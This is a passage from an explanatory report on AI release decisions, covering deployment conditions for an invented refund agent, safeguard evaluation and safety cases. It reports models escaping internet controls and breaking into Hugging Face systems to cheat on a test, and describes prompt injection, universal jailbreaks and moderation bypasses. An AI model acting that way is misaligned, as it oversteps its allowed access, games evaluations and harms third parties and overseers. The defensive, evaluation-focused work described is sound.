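Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that society learns about the harm at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Their conclusion depends on this assumption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about the harm by using the technology, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

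His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible users who adopt the technology. Suppose an AI system brings $1 million of benefit per period, and there is a 30% chance that it also does $4 million of harm. Releasing it to all possible users loses $200,000 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether the system is harmful. There is a 70% chance that it isn't, and then everyone can use it for another period. If the second period's $1 million is worth $900,000 today, that period adds $630,000 on average, so the release is worth $430,000 overall.

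Without any learning, release would make sense only if the chance of harm were below 25%. With it, the limit rises to about 39%. (The January 2024 version prints the general formula for this limit with a sign wrong. The 39% follows from the payoff formula in its proof.)

Gans agrees that the case for speed is weaker if adoption is irreversible. People who would otherwise have adopted the technology fully should then hold back, but pessimists may still want to adopt a little to learn more about it.

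He also explains that testing can replace use for products that behave much the same in the laboratory and in the market, such as drugs and buildings. Testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but have broad effects on behaviour once people use it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, adds two more examples, the costs of misinformation and whether AI will replace workers. GPT-4o's sycophancy fits this argument because it came to light only in general use.

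But this argument applies only to harms that tests can't reveal, and testing can find many AI faults, including Grok's. Releasing the refund agent to find out how it handles injected notes would risk $230,000 for information that red-teamers have a good chance of providing for $15,000.

Gans's model also rests on optimistic assumptions about what happens after release. In the model, full adoption reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and if adoption is reversible, people can then stop it completely. With Grok, the harm was plain within days, but the pictures were still online weeks later. The hypothetical agent that rejects claims in imperfect English might be used for years without anyone noticing the harm.

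Even when use is the best way to learn whether a system is harmful, a little use may be enough. A limited release is therefore a middle course between checking a system fully first and releasing it to everyone. In Gans's model, releasing a system to a quarter of its possible users gives a 25% chance of discovering a harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users provide more information than later ones. With one plausible setting of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for a certain answer has a 50% chance of providing it. The economists assumed both formulas rather than estimating them from data. Gans's article for general readers, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited.

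### Optimistic developers

Guerreiro and colleagues also ask who should make the decision. In their model, the regulator first either allows a full release or requires a trial on a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve the system or withdraw it. The regulator requires the trial if the system's harms are uncertain enough, and otherwise allows the full release.

They prefer this to making developers pay for harm because developers may honestly believe their products are safe. Suppose the developer of the invented agent would have to pay the full $230,000 if damage occurred, but thinks the chance of a fault is 10%, while the approver thinks it is 30%. The developer's expected saving from a check is $14,700, so it skips the check. A regulator could charge optimistic developers a higher tax in advance, but then developers would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.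 Limits on what a company can be made to pay weaken liability further, as in Shavell's model.

Guerreiro and colleagues weaken this argument by judging every outcome by the regulator's beliefs and assuming that developers are never more worried than the regulator. They therefore partly assume their conclusion that the regulator should decide. If a nervous regulator blocked a harmless system, that would not be a mistake under their model. They also leave out fixed testing costs, such as the red-teamers' $15,000, and acknowledge that including them would leave some systems neither tested nor released.

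Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have also changed their recommendation since the first version of their paper (2023), which found that approval or mandatory testing alone was insufficient, and that combining testing with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In separate work on regulating the direction of innovation, Gans found that liability and other measures after the event outperform prior restrictions in many scenarios. None of these results is enough to decide whether a real product should face conditions before release, because each depends on assumptions that the approver has to check.

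The table lists the features that should influence this decision. A single serious feature, such as lasting harm to outsiders, can outweigh several that favor the other choice.

| Feature | Favours checking first | Favours releasing and watching |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Permanent, or more than the company could survive | Small and easy to reverse |
| Who suffers it | People who gain nothing from the system | Mainly the company itself |
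| Compensation | The company could not pay, or victims would not sue | The company can pay and expects to have to |
| Visibility in use | Nobody would notice for months | Somebody would notice within days |
| Testing | A tester can trigger the fault | Only real use would reveal it |
| Likelihood | Similar systems have often had the fault | Similar systems have rarely had it |
| Delay | Costs little | Deprives people of something they need |

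## Writing a condition that can be met or failed

Suppose the approver of the invented refund agent decides to check first. The red-teamers hide instructions in 200 order notes, and six of the notes get the agent to pay a wrongful refund. The approver then has to turn this finding into a condition.

A first draft of the condition might be "improve resistance to manipulation". The makers could add a warning to the agent's instructions, stop one of the six notes and truthfully report an improvement. If the approver replied that this wasn't enough, the wording would not settle the argument. A better draft is: "Refunds above $50 need staff approval. The payment system enforces the limit, and someone outside the team has shown that it works on the release version." A tester can check this by trying to get a $60 refund from that version without staff approval and seeing whether the money arrives.

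### From a finding to a condition

Ethics boards at American universities and hospitals review research on people, and they can approve a study with conditions. Under 2010 guidance from the US health department (HHS), a board may do this only if it can find that the study satisfies every requirement for approval, assuming the researcher meets the conditions. If it can't, it must not approve the study yet.

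One example in the guidance is a study with a risk of bleeding, where the board doesn't know whether the researcher will exclude people who have recently taken aspirin. If the board asks the researcher to clarify this, it generally can't approve the study yet, because its view of the risk depends on the answer. If the board instead requires the researcher to exclude anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days, it can approve the study on that condition, and an administrator can check that the researcher has added those words to the plan.

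The same applies to the refund agent. "Explain how the agent treats instructions in order notes" is a question, and the approver needs the answer before deciding. An approver isn't ready to write a condition until they can say what would make the agent acceptable.

To pass the six tests in British planning policy, a condition must be necessary, relevant to planning, relevant to the development, enforceable, precise and reasonable (Board and Smith, 2026, *Planning Conditions Webinar Slides*). *Use of planning conditions* adds that the planning authority must give clear reasons for every condition and keep the number to a minimum.

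American nuclear regulators write into the licence a list of inspections, tests and analyses that the operator must carry out, each with its own acceptance criteria. Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 4* (2023) puts the number of these items at 364 for a single reactor. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*, the operator may run the reactor only after a formal finding that the reactor meets all the criteria.

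AI developers can't copy this completely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. But a refund limit is ordinary software, so the retailer can specify it exactly.

### Four conditions for the refund agent

A full condition has eight parts. The table gives them for the invented agent's refund limit.

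| Part | Refund limit |
|---|---|
| Failure | Hidden instructions in an order note make the agent pay a wrongful refund (6 of 200 in testing) |
| Mitigation | The payment system holds any refund that would take an order's total above $50 until a member of staff approves it |
| Effect required | The agent can't pay out more than $50 on one order by itself |
| Test and pass mark | 300 attempts to exceed the limit, including repeated small refunds; none succeeds |
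| Version and settings | Release 2.0, with the instructions, tools and payment settings planned for launch |
| Who confirms | The head of payments audit, who does not report to the product manager |
| Act blocked | Connecting the agent to the live payment system |
| If it fails | The agent stays disconnected until the makers have repaired the limit and it passes the whole test |

The limit belongs in the payment system because a hidden instruction might override a limit written in the agent's own instructions. It covers the order's total because otherwise an attacker who can get $50 once could ask for it ten times. The figure of 300 attempts is a placeholder, since the right number depends on how low a failure rate the test has to rule out.

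A hidden instruction could still win an attacker $50, so the approver adds a condition on the notes themselves:

> Hidden instructions in order notes can make the agent pay wrongful refunds. The retailer may not open the agent to all customers until a classifier screens every note and stops nearly all such instructions. The fraud team will try 1,000 new hidden instructions on release 2.0, using its launch settings. No more than two of them may cause a wrongful refund. The classifier must also let through at least 4,975 of 5,000 ordinary notes. If release 2.0 fails either requirement, the agent stays in its pilot, and the fraud team writes new instructions for the next test.

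Without the pass mark for ordinary notes, the makers could pass the test by having the system block every note. After a failure, the fraud team writes new instructions because the makers might otherwise fix the system only against the ones they have already seen.

The approver should check that this second condition is still necessary. With the limit in place, ten wrongful refunds a day would cost at most $500 instead of $5,000, but that is still up to $182,500 a year. If the number of attacks stayed the same, cutting their success rate from 3% to 0.2% would save about $170,000 a year, which is more than the classifier's first-year cost of $93,000, including staff time spent on innocent notes. With a limit of $10, the saving would be only about $34,000, and the approver should drop the condition.

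The third condition is about stopping the agent:

> The agent could keep paying wrongful refunds after staff notice a problem. The retailer may not start the pilot until the duty manager has a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment system and passes its conversations to staff. The agent must stop paying refunds within 60 seconds of the duty manager using the switch. The head of payments audit will test the switch on release 2.0, with its launch settings and 100 simulated conversations running. There will be three tests without warning, one of them on a Saturday night. If any refund goes out after the 60 seconds, the pilot may not start until a repaired switch passes all three tests.

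The 60-second limit is based on the possible loss. The agent handles about seven conversations a minute. If every one ended in a wrongful refund of $50, a minute's delay would cost about $350 and an hour's about $21,000. Some developers can stop their systems in a similar time. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction.

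The last condition covers the logs:

> Wrongful refunds could go unnoticed until the monthly accounts. The retailer may not start the pilot until release 2.0, running with its launch settings, records the order note, the amount, the agent's reason and the software version for every refund. Each morning a named fraud analyst will compare these records with the warehouse's list of returned goods and report any mismatch to the duty manager. In a five-day trial, the head of payments audit will plant 20 wrongful refunds, and the analyst must report each one by noon the next day. If the analyst misses any, the retailer must improve the check and repeat the trial before starting the pilot.

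An engineer could show in five minutes that the agent writes a log. The trial is longer because it also tests whether anyone reads the log and acts on it.

### Choosing which act to block

These conditions block three different acts. In general, a condition should block the first act that would let the failure do serious harm. The agent could lose real money as soon as it has access to the live payment system, even if only testers can talk to it, so the refund limit must be confirmed before the agent gets that access. The switch and the logs have to be ready for the pilot, when the first real customers arrive.

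The classifier isn't needed until the full launch. Suppose the pilot covers 500 conversations a day and one in a thousand ends in a wrongful refund. With the limit in place, the retailer would lose at most $50 every two days. The pilot would also supply examples of real order notes.

Blocking an act too early also causes problems. If the approver barred all use of the agent until the classifier passed its test, nobody could run the test. *Use of planning conditions* allows a condition to stop all work only if the requirement is so fundamental that the authority would otherwise have to refuse permission.

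An approver can also allow one part of a proposal and hold back the rest. In an example from HHS, a researcher wants to enrol people aged 12 to 65, including pregnant women, but gives too little information about children and pregnant women. The board can let the study begin with other adults. That smaller study must be scientifically valid and meet every requirement even if the board never approves the rest. By the same reasoning, the refund agent's pilot should be acceptable even if the full launch never happens.

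Some fixes depend on another company. The retailer can't order its AI supplier to retrain the model, but the approver can forbid the launch until the supplier has done so. British planners use this negative wording for work on land the developer doesn't control, but only if there is some prospect of the work happening in time.

For a powerful model, the first dangerous step may be using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused internal deployment of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents during its use. It then rebuilt the safety system, adding tests based on the failures it had seen.

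### The Hugging Face incident

Another incident that month began in OpenAI's own tests of how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main motive was to cheat by finding the answers to the test. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited.

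A condition on public release would not have prevented this, because no release review would have taken place. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to an update to the company's first announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had safeguards for its public products but deliberately left them out of this test to find out the most the models could do. That is a reasonable aim, and a rule that release safeguards must always stay on would defeat it. Testers who switch them off need other protection, such as stronger isolation, close monitoring and someone with the authority to stop the test.

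OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the higher "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An approver who relies on such a threshold has to measure a model's abilities before it is safe to test them freely.

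The release safeguards might have made a large difference. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. So a good result for the public product is weak evidence about the same model in a laboratory without those protections. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

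People had also missed earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. An internal team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, and by July 8 the models were back on the internet. Its security monitoring flagged the activity only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. A condition on logs should therefore specify who reads them and whom that person tells. A condition for stopping a system should also specify who may restart it, and on what evidence.

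OpenAI has since set requirements for earlier activities. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes compulsory monitoring for training and testing that involves tools, starting with models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident. If staff receive a top-level alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

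eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models accessed real organisations.

### When a condition can wait

An approver can defer a condition until after release if the system would be acceptable without the mitigation until the deadline. If the approver would have refused the release without the mitigation, deferring the condition means releasing the system with the condition unmet.

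Suppose the hypothetical retailer launches the agent to everyone with the old $500 limit and promises a classifier by the end of the quarter. At ten wrongful refunds a day, it could lose $450,000 in those 90 days, and the promise would not reduce that loss. In the pilot with the $50 limit, the same delay would cost at most $2,250, so the retailer can run the pilot before the classifier is ready.

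Deferral also makes sense when the evidence can come only from real use, such as how many customers try hidden instructions. The approver could require the fraud team to count the attempts during the first 30 days after launch. The agent returns to the pilot if there are more than 500 attempts a day, which would mean about one wrongful refund a day at the classifier's pass mark.

Deferred conditions often run late, as they have with cancer drugs, so missing the deadline should have an automatic consequence. "Permission ends on June 30 unless the head of payments audit has confirmed the result" is better than "the retailer will report by June 30". Approvers should be wary of extensions. *Use of planning conditions* says a second temporary permission is rarely justifiable, since the authority can normally grant or refuse permanent permission after the first.

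A requirement can be unmet at a checkpoint without its final deadline being postponed. The NRC's *NRO Office Instruction NRO-REG-103* covers tests that a reactor's operator has not completed 225 days before it plans to load fuel. The operator must describe how it will complete them, and the reactor must still meet the criteria before it operates.

If a system is already in use, the approver can defer part of a condition. HHS gives the example of a study that needs a new screening procedure. People already in the study may continue, but the researcher can't enrol anyone new until a board member has checked the revised plan. If the retailer found a minor fault, it could likewise keep the agent in its current shops but not add it to others until someone had confirmed the repair.

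### Common faults

The makers can meet some conditions just by handing over a document. If the condition is "Submit an assessment of prompt-injection risk", they could meet it with an assessment reporting that 3% of attacks succeed. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that oversight of AI often ends with a report instead of controlling whether a system goes into use. He works for an AI assurance firm and offers no count of how often this happens. A document is enough only when the approver needs the document itself, such as a researcher's certificate of ethics training.

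Other conditions have no pass mark. The makers of the refund agent have already met the condition "red-team the agent before launch", even though the red-teaming produced six wrongful refunds. "Test it to the satisfaction of the security team" is little better, because it hands the approver's decision to that team. British planning guidance rejects conditions of this kind. The approver should decide what result is good enough, and the security team can then confirm whether the agent achieved it.

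A condition such as "comply with data protection law" only repeats an existing duty, so planners would reject it as unnecessary. The approver could instead name a particular failure, such as the system reading one customer's address to another, and say how someone will test for it.

The easiest fault to miss is testing a different version from the one that will be used, because the evidence looks complete. Suppose the head of payments audit makes all 300 attempts on a test copy of the payment system, where the limit is $50, but the live system still allows $500. The agent passes and can still pay out $500 on its first day. A test of the right version can also give the wrong result if it is unlike real use. OpenAI recommends that tests reflect the kinds and lengths of task a model will do in deployment. If the refund agent's customers often send 20 messages, a test of single messages could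 miss a fault that appears only late in a conversation.

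## Confirming that a mitigation works

The invented refund agent has a classifier that screens order notes for hidden instructions. The table lists six things to establish about that classifier, in the order to check them. The first two checks take minutes, and a failure in either makes the others pointless, so they come first. For example, a week of red-teaming provides no evidence about the classifier if it was off at the time.

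| What to establish | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The classifier exists | The approver watches it block a test note |
| It is on in the release version | Test notes entered through the website, the app and the call centre all appear in its log |
| It works in ordinary use | It catches the hidden instructions among last month's real order notes |
| It holds under attack | No more than two of 1,000 new hidden instructions cause a wrongful refund |
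| Staff can act on it | The night shift deals correctly with ten planted alerts |
| It doesn't block too much | At least 4,975 of 5,000 ordinary notes get through |

After a repair, the testers should repeat all their tests. An engineer may have turned the classifier off to work on it and left it off. A classifier made stricter to stop an attack may also block more harmless notes.

### How each check can go wrong

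Outsiders often have to take a safeguard's existence on trust. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* looked at what four AI companies had published about their safeguards against biological misuse. xAI stated that it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they were, and Google DeepMind did not specify in its report that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. Both companies may have had good safeguards, but readers could not confirm this from the published information.

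A safeguard can also be in place but miss part of the traffic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found faulty settings in OpenAI's products that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. The monitors may have correctly classified all the content that reached them. To rule out this fault, a tester can send harmless marked messages through every route into and out of the system and check that each one appears in the monitor's log.

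Tests of ordinary use are misleading when the questions are too easy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports test results for an agent that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. On OpenAI's standard questions about forbidden content, 98.8% to 100% of the agent's answers were safe, depending on the category. On a newer set with longer conversations, modelled on real ones, the range was 80.3% to 98.9%. OpenAI deliberately made the newer set difficult, so these scores don't show how often the agent fails in everyday use.

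Replaying real conversations gives a better estimate. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and counted the answers that broke its rules. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 answers in 100,000 would count as harassment. To check the method, it used the same process to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the estimates with that model's real record. The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare problems. The hypothetical retailer could replay a month of order notes in the same way before any customer uses the agent.

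Developers can easily mistake blocking one attack for having a safeguard that works against others. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and after more work on the safeguards it succeeded on none. That 0% applies only to this one jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones, though its testers had inside information that real attackers would lack.

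Rerunning old attacks on new models, as OpenAI does with models such as GPT-6 Astra, catches faults that return, but someone also has to invent new attacks. In December 2025, UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* reported that AISI had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Some mitigations depend on people. ChatGPT Agent asks its user to confirm certain actions, and in tests it did so before every financial transaction. That result doesn't show that users read the question before clicking "yes". OpenAI tested its own staff more directly by sending red-teamers' conversations through its normal process for catching abuse for two days. Staff reviewed and banned the accounts, but the published result doesn't include how long the bans took, which an approver would want to know. An alert is also useless if nobody acts on it, as happened with the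 early signs of the Hugging Face break-in.

Developers who concentrate on stopping attacks can overlook the harmless requests their safeguards block. One of ChatGPT Agent's monitors caught 83.8% of the dangerous biology content in a deliberately hard test, but about 35% of what it flagged was not dangerous. OpenAI accepted these false positives to catch more dangerous content. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models. Because they also hinder harmless users, OpenAI lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

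The share of blocked notes that are innocent also depends on how common attacks are. The invented classifier blocks about 50 innocent notes a day. If customers send 300 malicious notes a day, most of the notes it blocks are malicious. If they send only ten, five out of six blocked notes are innocent, although the classifier hasn't changed. The condition therefore limits the share of innocent notes that are blocked.

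### Limits outside the model

The refund agent's $50 limit is much easier to confirm than its classifier. The payment software applies the same rule whatever the agent writes. An engineer can read the rule, and a tester can try $49, $50 and $51, then several small refunds on one order. A model's behaviour depends on text that an attacker can phrase in endless ways, and it may change whenever the supplier retrains the model. A failure rate measured by testing that behaviour holds only for the attacks the testers tried.

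To protect ChatGPT Agent against prompt injection, OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages and put other defences around it. In tests where an attacker tried to make the agent fetch and leak private data, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for Operator o3, an earlier OpenAI agent. It refused 89% of requests for high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator o3. These tests covered the model's behaviour without the other defences.

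OpenAI also set limits outside the model. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted what the agent's command-line tool could download. A tester can confirm that memory is off by checking that the agent can't reach any stored memories, without having to guess how an attacker would ask for them.

Training can improve behaviour substantially. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the model itself still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an approver would not accept a payment limit that failed that often.

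Outside limits have weaknesses too. They are software, so they can contain bugs, and makers may relax them later. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit the memory and download restrictions. If it changed them, an approver who had relied on them would need new evidence.

Simple checks can't deal with every risk. A refund is easy to check because it passes through the payment system as an amount of money, but dangerous advice reaches the user as text, and something has to judge what that text means to tell it apart from harmless text. Developers of frontier models therefore depend heavily on training and classifiers to prevent misuse, and need a way to show that these are good enough.

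### The UK institute's five principles

AISI proposed a process for this in February 2025. It has five steps, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out for developers of frontier models:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A policy that users may not carry out cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. The developer should add which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
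2. List the planned safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful results, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect and document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can come from red-teaming, from existing sets of test questions or from automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
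4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outsiders and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The list of safeguards is useful even for a small system. For the hypothetical refund agent, the classifier is a system safeguard, and requiring customers to log in is an access safeguard. If the retailer has no maintenance safeguards to list, the classifier will probably become less effective as attackers learn to evade it.

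Deciding what is sufficient is the hardest part. A developer could follow all five steps, find that red-teamers need 30 hours to get past the safeguards, and still not know whether 30 hours is enough. The AI Security Institute took up this problem in May 2025 in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which covers what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk, and presents a worked example.

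### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The assistant's developer has to show that, with safeguards, it adds less than a set amount of risk.

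Experts first write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need to cause harm. Red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfil them, while the developer records how long they spend evading the safeguards and how many requests succeed. A separate team measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban. When the main red-teamers do something that would have got them banned, the developer lets them keep their account and adds the time needed to regain access to their recorded time.

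These times feed what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It estimates the expected harm per year as:

*a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the harm from a successful one. The function *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t* on the attempt, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. Safeguards lower it by making the same progress take longer, so more people give up before they succeed.

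Suppose, for illustration, that 100 novices a year attempt something that would do $10 million of harm. Half give up after 4 weeks and the other half after 12. The developer will accept at most $10 million of added harm a year.

| Situation | Chance of success in 4 weeks | Chance of success in 12 weeks | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | $5 million | – |
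| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 6% | $40 million | $35 million |
| Each week of progress costs one more week of evasion | 1% | 3% | $20 million | $15 million |
| Each week of progress costs three more weeks of evasion | 0.5% | 1.5% | $10 million | $5 million |

The developer's safeguards pass red-teaming here if they quadruple the time attackers need, but not if they only double it.

Under Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming while people use it, and corrects any dangerous rise in risk within a month. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to turn better help into harm. A correction within a month is therefore quick enough.

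### Weak links in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It rests on six assumptions, "some of which are false", although they argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of them all. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. If publicity about a jailbreak tripled the attempts in the last row of the table, the expected harm would rise to $30 million. The assistant would have added $25 million of that, so the safeguards would fail the threshold even though they were no easier to evade.

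Experts have to estimate the number of attempts (*a*) and the harm each success would do (*D*). Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so experts have few cases to learn from. If either estimate is three times too low, the expected harm will be three times too low. A developer should therefore show how far off each estimate could be before the conclusion changes.

Red-teaming results can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. If the experts leave a route to harm out of their set of requests, nobody tests it. Red-teamers may also get bored, or may prefer not to delay a launch if they own shares in the company. In the example, red-teamers therefore earn bonuses for success, and people with such a stake are excluded.

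The time an attacker spends on evasion must also keep growing as they make progress. If a novice finds one universal jailbreak in a day and can use it for months, they spend only that day on evasion. With the figures above, the expected harm would be about $39 million a year, almost as much as with no safeguards. AISI's testers often needed only hours to find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, although they had more help than a novice would. A safety case for such a model depends heavily on how fast the developer finds and blocks each new jailbreak.

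The example's evidence that the developer will respond within a month is weak, because it is the developer's own policy. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, and a successful drill would be much better evidence. Even a fast response may be too slow for some harms, and Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about attacks that take only a few days.

OpenAI tried to measure part of this directly. People without a background in biology took two hour-long quizzes about making biological agents, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. They averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it on one subject, and 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it on the other. The study was too small to detect anything but a large difference, and an hour-long quiz is a poor substitute for months of work. But the quiz tests whether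 the protected product helps a novice, which has to be inferred when using the uplift model.

### Reporting results that others can compare

Even good evidence is hard to use if every developer reports it differently. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT Agent caught 83.8% of dangerous biology content in one test, and the whole monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% in a later test. The company used different test sets and measured different parts of the system, so the rise may not mean the safeguards improved. The later figures also don't include the share of false alarms.

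*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Under these, developers should test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report the results for each type of biological risk, along with the false-positive rate on harmless requests. They should also report, in a standard form, how easily people can get past the safeguards and how capable the model is when they do. This capability matters because a jailbreak that impairs the model is less dangerous than one that leaves its abilities intact.

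GovAI also wants a separate report for each major way of offering a model, since a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. This is the most useful recommendation for the hypothetical retailer, because if the AI company tested its safeguards only in its own chatbot, the retailer can't assume that the version it bought has them.

Under the other recommendations, developers should specify how they will tighten safeguards as models become more helpful in biology, and how they will reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge. Vetted scientists should get fuller access, with extra oversight to make up for any restrictions that developers relax for them.

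GovAI acknowledges that current tests concentrate on safeguards in the model and largely miss access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches combined "safeguard levels" that would cover all three. Shared levels would help approvers but would first require reliable measurements. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend a best combination of safeguards because measuring their resistance to new attacks is still an active area of research.

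### Government testers at OpenAI

OpenAI did this kind of testing with two government bodies in 2025. In May, AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August.

OpenAI gave AISI far more access than a customer gets. AISI's testers could use unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. They could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI also turned off particular safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

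The two teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and in response OpenAI repaired parts of the product, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. AISI found the faulty settings that let content bypass moderation because it tested the whole product. Testing the model alone could not have found them, since the fault was not in the model.

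By the time ChatGPT Agent launched, four rounds of testing had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI had patched all seven, but AISI had not yet confirmed the repaired version. OpenAI planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing.

According to OpenAI, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI concludes that a real attacker would probably be banned before finding one. That is plausible, but bans were turned off during these tests, so the conclusion also depends on the separate two-day trial of the banning process.

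The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team understand the system before they attacked the released product. They found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

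CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made these faults useless to an attacker. After further analysis, it built an attack that got past those protections and succeeded about half the time. Its testers would have reached the wrong conclusion if they had only examined each fault separately. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements.

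The UK work supports checking safeguards before release. Skilled testers with good access found serious faults, and OpenAI could repair many of them before the public used the product. CAISI's result shows that such checks still miss some faults and a developer can correct some faults very quickly after release.

But the one business day is counted from CAISI's report, not from the product's launch. An attacker who found the same faults would not have reported them, and a later fix would not have undone anything the attacker did in a user's name. An approver who chooses to release and watch should therefore ask who will be looking for faults and whether they are likely to find them before an attacker does.

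AISI was still finding jailbreaks in 2026, so an approver shouldn't demand proof that none exist before approving a system. The approver can instead require that skilled testers need at least a set amount of time to find one, and that the developer complete a drill before launch in which it fixes a newly reported jailbreak by a deadline.

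## How much testing a condition needs

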